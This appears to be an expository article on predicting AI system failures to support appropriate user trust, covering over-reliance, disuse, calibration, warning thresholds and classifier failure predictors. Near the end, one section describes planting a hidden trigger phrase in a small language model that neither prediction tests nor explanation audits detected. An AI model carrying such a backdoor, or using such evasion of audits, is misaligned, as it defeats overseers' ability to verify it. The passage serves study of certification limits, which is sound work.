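# Predicting when an AI system will fail as a means of sustaining user trust: approaches and limits

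## Disuse, over-reliance and the idea of warning users about failure

Failure prediction means estimating in advance when, where or why an AI system that advises people is likely to be wrong. A *failure predictor* is any method that produces such an estimate, for a single input or a kind of input. A *failure signal* is what the user sees of the estimate, which may be a number, a label, a warning, a description or a refusal to answer. The hope is that people who know roughly where a system makes errors will keep using it after encountering one, and will also reject the particular answers that are wrong.

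### Good aids dropped, bad aids followed

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and that they penalise the tools more harshly than they would a human adviser. People can therefore abandon a tool after one visible error even if it performs better than they do.

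People also over-rely on AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers picked details that a language model would probably get wrong, and the model they used almost always did. In the experiment that also measured confidence, people without the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, while people who could consult it answered 10% correctly. Yet the average confidence rating was 76 for those with the AI and 30 for those without it. People with the AI could answer "I don't know" but almost never did. The result shows that people will follow a bad aid, but it is little evidence of how often they encounter one, because the researchers chose questions to make the AI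 fail.

Over-reliance and disuse both predate AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

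The usual terms for such cases come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of how people work with automated equipment. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, which can cause both misuse and disuse.

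Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers overlook how rare the fault is. If a machine has one fault per thousand checks, a monitor that catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks will sound about ten false alarms for every true one. An operator who learns to ignore it is behaving reasonably. Warnings about an AI system's answers have the same problem. If a failure predictor keeps the same detection and false alarm rates, a larger share of its warnings will be false as the AI becomes more accurate.

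### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the user's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the user then does. They link the two with a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may doubt the controller but use it anyway because they doubt their own manual control more. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Researchers measure trust by asking users and reliance by observing them, and a failure signal that changes one may not change the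 other.

Lee and See ask designers to aim for trust that matches what the system can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) can lead to disuse. They also want trust to be discerning, meaning that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and specific to a particular function at a particular moment. For example, a driver with this kind of trust might leave steering to the lane-keeping system on a dry motorway but take over in snow.

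Their review also contains an early argument for warning people. In the experiments they cover, a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large fault that produced a constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. People who expected perfection, however, stopped using automation once they found it imperfect, a finding Lee and See take from Mary Dzindolet and colleagues. Constant faults are easier to handle because users can learn to correct for them, as an operator might with a pump that always delivers a tenth too little. No fixed correction works for a chatbot that gets one question in ten wrong, so its user needs information specific to each answer.

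### Four outcomes of a piece of advice

When an AI system advises on a choice between two options, such as granting or refusing a loan, its advice is right or wrong and the user follows or overrides it, which gives four outcomes.

| | User follows the AI | User overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the decision is right | Disuse: the decision is wrong |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance: the decision is wrong | Appropriate reliance: the decision is right |

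Many papers call the top-right cell under-reliance, which is disuse in a single decision. The table does not record disuse by people who stop using the system altogether, and an experiment that shows every participant advice on every trial cannot detect it. When there are more than two options, a user can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. *Error recovery* accounts for this by measuring the share of the system's wrong answers that users replace with the right one.

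The table does not account for what the user would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a stricter scheme that records the user's own answer before the advice appears. Over-reliance then means switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, so someone who would have made the same mistake unaided does not count as over-reliant.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally that the table classifies decisions in hindsight. Suppose that on some type of case a user is right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, and nothing about an individual case shows which of them to believe. Following the AI is then the better choice whenever they disagree, but the table records over-reliance each time the AI turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues instead compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who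 has the same information. They divide the user's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and the loss from following it on the wrong cases. The four outcomes are still the most convenient way to read an experiment, but some of the "over-reliance" may have been sensible.

### Why more trust only trades one error for another

Persuading people to trust an AI more changes how often they follow it. It does not help them pick the cases. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out the consequence for a two-option task in which the user cannot tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right with probability *p* and the user follows it on a share *A* of cases, the expected accuracy of the final decisions is

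accuracy = *A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases and a user follows its advice 70% of the time, whether or not it is right. The user makes 58 right decisions, overrides right advice 21 times and accepts wrong advice 21 times. If a reassuring message raises the rate of following advice, *A*, to 90%, overrides of right advice fall to 7 and acceptances of wrong advice rise to 27. At *A* = 100%, accuracy reaches the AI's own 70% and can go no higher, because the user no longer contributes to the decisions.

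In this example, the extra trust from the reassuring message prevents 14 errors of disuse and causes 6 of over-reliance, so it helps if both kinds of error are equally harmful. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.3 times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it easily could in medicine, the message makes things worse.

Real users behave much like this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group followed right advice more often than the first (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Its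 decisions were correct 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the first group and 75% for the AI alone. The evidence for the fall in overriding is weaker. A test across all four groups in the experiment did not detect it, though a pooled comparison found that people who saw separate verdicts overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, against 41.9% for those who did not. There is no sign in either analysis that the extra information helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

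The same group of users can also make both errors, which makes a general push toward more or less reliance look even less promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI answering questions. The people missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

### Four forms of failure signal

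A signal can be a *confidence score* attached to each answer, which is the system's stated probability that the answer is correct. For example, a plant-identification app might show "93% match" next to the name of a species, and this number can differ for every photograph.

Describing a system's weaknesses gives users a more general warning than predicting individual failures. For example, a car manual may warn that the lane-keeping camera stops detecting road markings in heavy rain or snow. The driver has to remember the warning and notice when it applies, but learns something about the system that will also be true on later journeys.

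The most common warning is probably a general statement that the system can make mistakes, like the line under a chatbot's text box. It is the same for every answer, so it cannot help users decide which answers to trust. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same criticism of language models that hedge everything they write. A Munich court considered a related point when it ruled that Google is liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). According to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), the court rejected the defence that users already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, because nothing in the content indicated that it was unreliable. The ruling concerns liability and is not evidence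 of how readers behave, but it distinguishes knowing that a system makes mistakes from having a reason to doubt a particular answer.

The remaining form is *deferral*, in which the system withholds its answer and passes the case to a person. For example, a banking app that has trouble reading the handwriting on a cheque sends the image to a clerk. Users cannot over-rely on the app's answer because they never see it. However, the clerk must spend time on every deferred cheque, including those the app would have read correctly.

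### Calibration and discrimination

How much any of these signals can achieve depends on the estimate behind it, and an estimate can be good in two different ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, so 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are correct. (Lee and See use the word differently, for the match between a person's trust and a system's abilities.) *Discrimination* is the degree to which a failure predictor scores wrong outputs as riskier than right ones.

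A system that answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and displays "80%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated. A user who is right only 60% of the time learns that the system is worth consulting, which may be enough to prevent disuse. But the display doesn't help the user identify the 20 wrong answers.

Another system with the same 80 right answers displays "95%" on 80 of its answers, 76 of them correct, and "20%" on the other 20, 4 of them correct. This display is also perfectly calibrated, but it puts 16 of the 20 errors in a small group that the user can check. The 4 wrong answers marked "95%" are *unflagged errors*, wrong outputs for which the predictor gave no warning, and the 4 right answers marked "20%" are flagged by mistake.

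The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under a curve that plots errors caught against false warnings). It equals the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A predictor with no discrimination scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The constant "80%" scores 0.5, and the two-level display scores 0.875.

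The gap between the two properties also appears in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found datasets on which an AI's confidence was much the same whether its answers were right or wrong. Yona and colleagues simulated how this affects a system that defers, using a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. The model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%. That share was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

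Even excellent discrimination between an AI's right and wrong answers has no effect until users act on it, and they may act on the wrong cues. Mishra and colleagues chose cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its photograph-based and specification-based verdicts agreed or conflicted. Participants who saw the verdicts agree still followed the AI more, while those who saw them conflict decided much as they would have without that information. The case for warning users therefore depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that someone can predict an AI system's failures well enough to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. The second is that people who see those predictions follow the system where it is right and override it where it is wrong.

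## What theory says a failure signal can do for its user

Even a good failure predictor can help its user only so much. For example, suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A predictor flags 70 of the wrong answers, along with 90 of the 900 right ones. Of the 160 flagged answers, 44% are wrong, compared with 30 of the 840 unflagged answers, or 3.6%. This predictor is useful, since a flagged answer is about twelve times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one.

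### Checking everything or only the flagged answers

A user who follows the AI every time ends up with 100 errors. A user who checks all 1,000 answers and catches half of the wrong ones ends up with 50. A user who checks only the flagged answers, and also catches half of the wrong ones there, ends up with 65, because 35 errors survive the check and nobody looks at the other 30. If *c* is the share of flagged errors that this selective user catches, then

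errors left = 30 + 70 × (1 − *c*).

The total falls below 50 only if *c* is greater than 50/70, or about 71%. It cannot fall below 30, no matter how careful the user is with the flagged answers.

If the two users are equally skilled, the signal saves effort. The selective user removes 35 errors with 160 checks, about one for every five checks. Checking the remaining 840 answers would remove another 15, one for every 56 checks.

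A selective user could plausibly reach 71%, because they can spend six times as long on each answer and errors are over four times as common among the flagged answers as among all 1,000. The higher error rate matters because inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, according to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output. But the catch rate could also be lower on flagged answers if the questions that are hard for the AI are hard for the user too.

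The calculation assumes that users never make a right answer wrong by checking it, which favours checking everything. If users wrongly changed 2% of the right answers they checked, checking everything would leave 68 errors and checking only the flagged answers would leave 67, so the full check would lose its advantage.

The 30 unflagged errors are a reason to keep some ordinary checking alongside the warnings. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this combination for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect in principle, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary review. Raising that share to 100% increased the numbers only to 21 and 27, because there were some types of error the AI could not detect.

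### Better systems make warnings less credible

Now suppose the AI improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, while the predictor still flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers it flags 7 of the 10 errors and 99 of the 990 right answers. Only 7 of the 106 warnings are correct, or 6.6%, compared with 44% before. In general, if *π* is the AI's error rate, *s* the share of errors flagged and *f* the share of right answers flagged, then

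share of warnings that are correct = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

To keep its warnings 44% correct, the predictor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 10% to 0.9%.

*MedPhysBench* (2026) tests how well language models find mistakes in medical physics calculations. Half of its test items contain a mistake, so it uses this formula to convert its results to a setting where 1% of calculations are wrong. On a test where half the items contain a mistake, the predictor in the example would look excellent, with 87.5% of its warnings correct.

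Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem in cars, where collisions are rare. Meyer and Bitan (2002) showed in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* that the problem is worse for skilled operators. They prevent many of the events that a warning should detect, so a larger share of the warnings they receive are false. Likewise, someone who rewrites ambiguous questions before asking a chatbot will get fewer wrong answers, and a larger share of the warnings they see will be false.

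The assumption that the predictor's rates stay fixed may not hold. Improving the AI might first remove the errors that were easiest to flag, which would lower the detection rate. It might also make right answers easier to recognise, which would lower the false alarm rate. Warnings also become less credible partly because the AI makes fewer errors. A user who ignores every warning from the improved AI accepts 10 errors, fewer than the 30 that remained with the old AI even after a perfect check of the flagged answers.

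### Setting the threshold

Most predictors produce a score, and a designer decides how high it must be before the user sees a warning. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. The table adds a stricter and a more lenient threshold to the original example, in which an AI gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong.

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Warnings that are correct | Unflagged errors | Catch rate needed to beat checking everything |
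|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 20 | 67% | 60 | Impossible |
| Original | 70 | 90 | 44% | 30 | 71% |
| Lenient | 90 | 360 | 20% | 10 | 56% |

The strict setting gives the most credible warnings, but it leaves 60 errors unflagged. A user who checks only the flagged answers is therefore left with at least 60 errors, more than the 50 that remain after checking every answer.

Which setting is best depends on the costs. *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on flagging suspect entries in databases, measures the value of a set of flags by the losses they avoid. Its formula amounts to

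value = (cost of a missed error × errors flagged) − (cost of a false alarm × right answers flagged).

If a missed error is as bad as 5 false alarms, the original threshold has the highest value, but if it is as bad as 20, the lenient threshold does.

This formula assumes that the user fixes every flagged error, but a user with time for only 160 checks cannot check all 450 warnings. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its human operator as a single detector. The threshold that was best for the alarm alone was not the best for the two together, because their joint performance also depended on the operator's workload and way of responding.

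The threshold affects both how readily people act on a warning and how far they assume that all is well without one, two habits that Meyer suggested separating in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). A strict threshold justifies acting on warnings but gives users less reason to trust unflagged answers, 6.4% of which are wrong. The lenient threshold reduces that share to 1.8%, but four out of five of its warnings are false. Designers must also choose a threshold before they know which answers are wrong. *The Checking Problem* (2026) notes that a threshold chosen with knowledge of the errors gives a minimum amount of checking that no reviewer can achieve in practice.

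### The user has to be better than the AI on flagged cases

Users can sometimes look up the correct answer, but often they can only replace a flagged answer with their own judgement. The AI in the original example is right on 90 of the 160 flagged answers, or 56%, so a user who replaces all of them reduces errors only by being right more often than that. Being right on 70% of the flagged questions would cut total errors from 100 to 78, while being right on 50% would raise them to 110. The improved AI is right on 99 of its 106 flagged answers, so the user would have to be right more than 93% of the time to reduce errors.

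A predictor can therefore identify the AI's weak spots accurately and still be useless to someone with the same weak spots. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that whether to give a case to a person should depend on the person's expected error on that case minus the AI's. They tested the idea on retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the AI about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%, partly because the doctors no longer had to look at the easy images and more of them could examine each hard one. The method needs an estimate of human error for every image, which the researchers could make because several doctors had graded each one. A hospital with one reading per image would have much less data for that estimate.

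A user without such records might go with whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that in some settings this rule does worse than the less accurate of the two parties, even if the person and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The same is true of any fixed rule that turns their two probabilities into a yes-or-no decision, unless it practically always follows the same party. This is because a confidence of 95% is correct on average but may be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees.

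The one exception is a party that is completely certain, since a calibrated party is never wrong when certain. One party can therefore safely make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every possible setting, so it does not show that following the more confident party usually fails. Records of how the two parties' errors coincide can also help people design better rules.

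### Confidence that fits the user's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a related reason why calibrated scores may not be enough. They assume that a rational user is more willing to act when their own confidence or the AI's is higher. For example, a loan officer who would approve an application when the AI puts the chance of repayment at 40% would, all else equal, also approve it at 60%. They prove that in some situations no such user can make the best decisions, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is also a valid guide.

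An invented example with 400 loan applications shows how this can happen. Each cell gives the number of applicants out of 100 who would repay.

| | Officer is doubtful | Officer is confident |
|---|---|---|
| **AI shows 40%** | 5 | 75 |
| **AI shows 60%** | 90 | 30 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 applicants marked 40% would repay, as would 120 of the 200 marked 60%. The officer's confidence is also slightly informative, with 105 repayments among the applicants the officer is confident about and 95 among the rest. The best policy is to lend in the cells with 75 and 90 repayments and refuse the rest, which gets 330 of the 400 decisions right. But this policy requires a confident officer to approve applicants marked 40% and refuse those marked 60%. An officer who never becomes less willing to lend as the AI's number rises can get at most 290 right. This pattern might arise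 if fraudsters wrote applications that won both the officer's confidence and a high estimate from the AI.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence *aligned* with the user's if raising either confidence level, or both, never lowers the actual rate of the outcome. The loan table violates this by as much as 60 percentage points: when the AI shows 60%, the repayment rate is 90% if the officer is doubtful but 30% if the officer is confident. The two researchers also prove that small violations do little harm. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, violations of up to 2 points need not lower the user's accuracy by more than 5 points.

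Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of user confidence, a form of *multicalibration*. The system would ask how confident the officer is and then show 5%, 75%, 90% or 30%. This takes more data than ordinary calibration, because the designer needs enough past cases at every level of user confidence.

The proof shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for signs of them in existing data from 471 people who had made 15,063 predictions across four tasks. People did better with the AI's advice than without it on all four tasks, but they outperformed the AI itself only at recognising cities in photographs, the task with the fewest violations of alignment. This is weak evidence for a link between alignment and performance, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

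*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. To create poor alignment in one group, the researchers skewed the 21 cards to show too few reds when the AI's probability was lower than the pile's share of reds, and too many when it was higher. When their first guess was not the best available, participants in better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best one.

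Skewing the cards also made that group's own evidence more misleading, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the skewed cards and changed only the AI's numbers, using multicalibration. The largest violation of alignment fell from 20 points to 12, and participants made the best final guess about 2 points more often. This improvement was small for a method that needed data from another 302 people.

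### When users trust and when they check

Users also have to decide whether a check is worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a task to hand to an AI and how thoroughly to check the result, with deeper checks taking more effort. A failure signal can change that choice. Suppose that in the original example a check takes 2 minutes and catches half of the errors, while an error that gets through takes 50 minutes to fix.

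Without a signal, a check saves 2.5 minutes on average (10% × ½ × 50), so the user should check everything. With the signal, a check saves 10.9 minutes on a flagged answer and 0.9 minutes on an unflagged one, so the user should check only the flagged answers. Total time lost to checks and errors falls from 75 hours to about 60, but the number of errors rises from 50 to 65. The user is therefore better off, but a patient or customer who suffers from the errors without doing any of the checking is worse off. With the improved AI, a check on a flagged answer saves only 1.7 minutes, so the user should ignore the warnings.

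This calculation takes the quality of the AI as given. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which users' checking also affects how safe developers make their systems. It defines trust as a behaviour, reduced monitoring, rather than an attitude. A user and a developer interact repeatedly, for ten rounds in the main simulations. The developer either pays extra to make a safe system or releases an unsafe one and risks a penalty. Some users always adopt the system without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and drop the system if it was unsafe. A more trusting type checks until it has seen three safe rounds in a row and then checks only a quarter of the time, which reduces the average number of checks from 10 to 4.75. The last type stops using the system after three unsafe rounds and then checks it only occasionally. Over time, users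 and developers copy the strategies that bring the highest payoffs.

The populations tend toward one of three outcomes:

- developers make unsafe systems and nobody uses them
- developers make unsafe systems and people use them widely
- developers make safe systems and people use them widely.

The safe outcome is stable when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the extra cost of making a safe one. A low cost of checking helps users and developers reach this outcome, and can partly make up for weak penalties. In simulations where the penalty was a fifth of the cost of safety, developers made safe systems as long as checking cost little. When checking cost an eighth of what a user gained from a safe system, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When it cost a quarter, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users then abandoned the systems.

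A failure signal that made checks easier might therefore have benefits beyond the individual answer, but the model supports this only by analogy. Users in the model check how a developer behaves, and their checks are always accurate, whereas a failure signal concerns a single answer and is often wrong. The model also leaves out users who stop using a system after seeing it make an error, because its safe systems never fail. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including treating all users as alike and representing regulators only as a fixed penalty.

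### What tests of predictions cannot rule out

All these calculations treat the predictor's detection and false alarm rates as known. In practice these rates come from tests on past cases, and Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a limit on what such tests can establish. Their *separation theorem* states that two models can match exactly in testing on every measure that can be calculated from their inputs, their outputs and the right answers, even though one model is much less accurate in use and reaches its answers in a different way. These measures include accuracy, confidence and calibration.

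The proof constructs such a pair of models using an input that is zero in every test case, such as a fault light that never came on. The first model ignores the light and the second gives it a large weight. Zero multiplied by any weight is zero, so the two models produce identical outputs throughout the test, and a monitor that reads only those outputs can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Once the light comes on in use, the second model starts making errors. In a demonstration on artificial data, the first model was 82% accurate at that point and the second was 41% accurate. A failure predictor based on the models' confidence would have had the same detection rate for both in testing, but it might flag none of the new errors.

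The proof is valid, but it shows little more than that a test cannot reveal what a model does with inputs the test leaves out. It does not show that ordinary systems often contain such a flaw, nor does it rule out a broader test that could reveal one.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a system against such failures requires examining how it reaches its answers. Their experiments give this mixed support. In one, they trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a rare cue in the training data. Adding the cue to other messages then fooled the classifier 88% of the time, compared with 28% when the cue had not been planted in training, while its measured accuracy rose from 73% to 89%. A measure of which features the classifier relied on rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which is still below the paper's 0.20 limit for refusing certification.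 In another experiment, they planted a trigger phrase in a small language model. The phrase fooled the model almost every time, but neither tests of its predictions nor an audit of its explanations revealed the problem, because both used text without the phrase.

The theorem applies only to evidence gathered before a system goes into use. A monitor that checks cases as they arrive could detect that the fault light has come on.

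## Tests of failure predictors for classifiers and perception systems

Researchers can test a failure predictor without users. They run an AI system on examples whose correct answers they know, use the predictor to score how likely each output is to be wrong, and check whether the wrong outputs get higher scores. Most of these tests use *classifiers*, systems that choose one label from a fixed list, such as the species of an animal in a photograph. A few use other perception systems, such as software that steers a car from camera images.

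### Scoring a predictor on ten answers

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets three wrong. The table ranks its answers by confidence score. The last column shows the error rate if a user accepts every answer down to that row.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | Wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 92% | Right | 25% |
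| 5 | 90% | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 85% | Right | 17% |
| 7 | 80% | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 70% | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 60% | Right | 22% |
| 10 | 50% | Wrong | 30% |

The AUROC here is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the lower confidence. Three wrong answers and seven right ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at rank 10 has lower confidence than all seven right answers, the one at rank 8 has lower confidence than six, and the one at rank 3 has lower confidence than two. The AUROC is therefore 15/21, or about 0.71.

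The last column shows the *risk-coverage curve*. Coverage is the share of answers the system gives rather than withholds, and risk is the error rate among the answers given. A clinic that passes uncertain scans to a doctor could use the curve to decide how many to pass on. In this example, withholding the three least confident answers cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. Withholding a fourth raises it to 17%, because the confident mistake at rank 3 is now one of six answers instead of one of seven.

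The average of the ten error rates approximates the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better. Here it is 0.19, compared with 0.06 for a perfect ranking and an average of 0.30 for random rankings. The AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that made one error in ten would have an average AURC of 0.10 even with random confidence scores, so a low AURC can come from an accurate classifier with a useless failure predictor.

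### The classifier's own confidence

The simplest predictor is the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer. A neural network computes a raw score *z* for each label and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function:

probability of label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all labels.

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Doubling the scores raises the top probability to 87%, so fairly small changes inside the network can make it look much more confident.

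Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established this probability as the baseline for other methods to beat. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on small photographs of 10 kinds of object, and 0.87 on photographs of 100 kinds. The probabilities were much less useful as numbers to show a user, because the average confidence of wrong answers was 86% on the digits and 80% on the 10 kinds of object. The digit classifier's average confidence on images of random noise was 91%, though its confidence was usually higher on real digits (AUROC 0.90).

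Designers who trust a classifier's confidence percentages can miss many of its errors. *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types* (2025) examined two classifiers that identify the type of application behind a stream of network traffic. Flagging every answer below 90% confidence would have missed about 60% of one classifier's errors and 40% of the other's.

### Distance from known examples

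A classifier can be confident about an input that looks more like the training examples of some other label. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, check for this with a *Trust Score*, which despite its name does not measure users' trust. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each label, discard the training examples that have few close neighbours, since these may be outliers.
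2. Measure the distance from the new input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted label, and to the nearest remaining example of any other label.
3. Divide the second distance by the first:

Trust Score = distance to nearest other label / distance to predicted label.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a mushroom as a chanterelle. If the nearest known chanterelle is at distance 4 and the nearest example of another species is at distance 2, the score is 0.5, which is a warning. With the distances swapped, the score would be 2. The distances can be between the raw inputs or between the network's internal representations of them.

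The Trust Score beat the classifiers' own confidence on five small datasets whose inputs had relatively few features. On images it helped little or not at all, and Jiang and colleagues describe their test with 100 kinds of object as essentially negative. Its advantage also shrank as they trained a classifier to be more accurate. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods on images of 10 kinds of object. The Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.88, and ordinary confidence had 0.92. They suggest that distances are less meaningful when inputs have very many dimensions.

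*ShiftGuard* (2026) reported a similar result with a simpler distance measure on the same 10 kinds of object. Confidence alone had an AUROC of about 0.92, and adding distance did not clearly improve it. A well-trained network's confidence may already contain most of the information in the distance. The paper did not test that explanation, and it used only one trained network.

The Trust Score also cannot, even in theory, catch errors that the best possible classifier would make too. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a low enough score means the classifier probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. If two mushroom species look identical in photographs, for example, both classifiers will confuse them.

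### Learning from past failures

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise when the first is likely to fail. Corbière and colleagues do this by estimating the probability that a classifier assigns to the *true* label. Suppose a classifier shown a dog gives 60% to "fox", 35% to "dog" and 5% to "cat". Its confidence is 60%, but the true label's probability is only 35%. In general, with *K* possible labels:

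- if the true label's probability is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other label can have a higher one
- if it is below 1/*K*, the answer is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1 and some other label must have more than 1/*K*.

Between these limits the answer could be either, though in practice Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers.

Nobody knows the true label when the system is in use, so a second network has to estimate its probability. The researchers first train the classifier and freeze it, then record the probability *c* that it gives the true label of each training example. The second network receives the classifier's internal features and produces an estimate *ĉ*. Training minimises the average squared error:

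loss = average of (*ĉ* − *c*)².

Finally, they fine-tune a separate copy of the classifier's early layers for the second network, which leaves the classifier's own answers unchanged.

The method beat ordinary confidence in all six tests, but usually only slightly. In the test with 10 kinds of object, AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers, the share of errors that went unflagged fell from 47.5% to 44.9%.

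An accurate classifier makes few mistakes for the second network to learn from, especially on the classifier's own training data. Training the second network on a separate 10% of the data made it worse on five of the six tests. The researchers note that when the classifier is accurate, such a small set contains no more errors than the training data.

The second model can also work from the input alone. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) ran a vision system on labelled images, recorded its accuracy on each, and trained a model to predict that accuracy from general features such as colour, texture and lines. The model can then reject a badly lit photograph before the vision system processes it. It predicted failures better than chance on tasks that included dividing a scene into regions and estimating how memorable a picture is. When the vision system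 produced its own confidence measure, that measure was often a better predictor than the model, but combining the two worked better than using either alone.

If someone can predict a system's failures, it may seem that they could have built a better system instead. Zhang and colleagues reply that knowing an output is wrong often reveals little about the right one. There are countless ways to outline the objects in a street scene, and ruling out one of them barely narrows the choice. With a yes-or-no question the predictor does something more modest, such as noticing that a black-and-white photograph cannot show whether a car is red. (A decision tree trained on a model's mistakes can go further and put the pattern of failures into words for users.)

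Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, applied the approach to a model that chose a car's speed and steering angle from video. They counted a failure if, at any moment in the next two seconds, the model differed from the human driver by more than a set amount:

failure = steering differs by at least 10° or speed differs by at least 5 km/h.

The researchers divided about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part and the failure predictor on another, then tested both on the third. The predictor needed separate data because the driving model did unusually well on the sequences it had been trained on.

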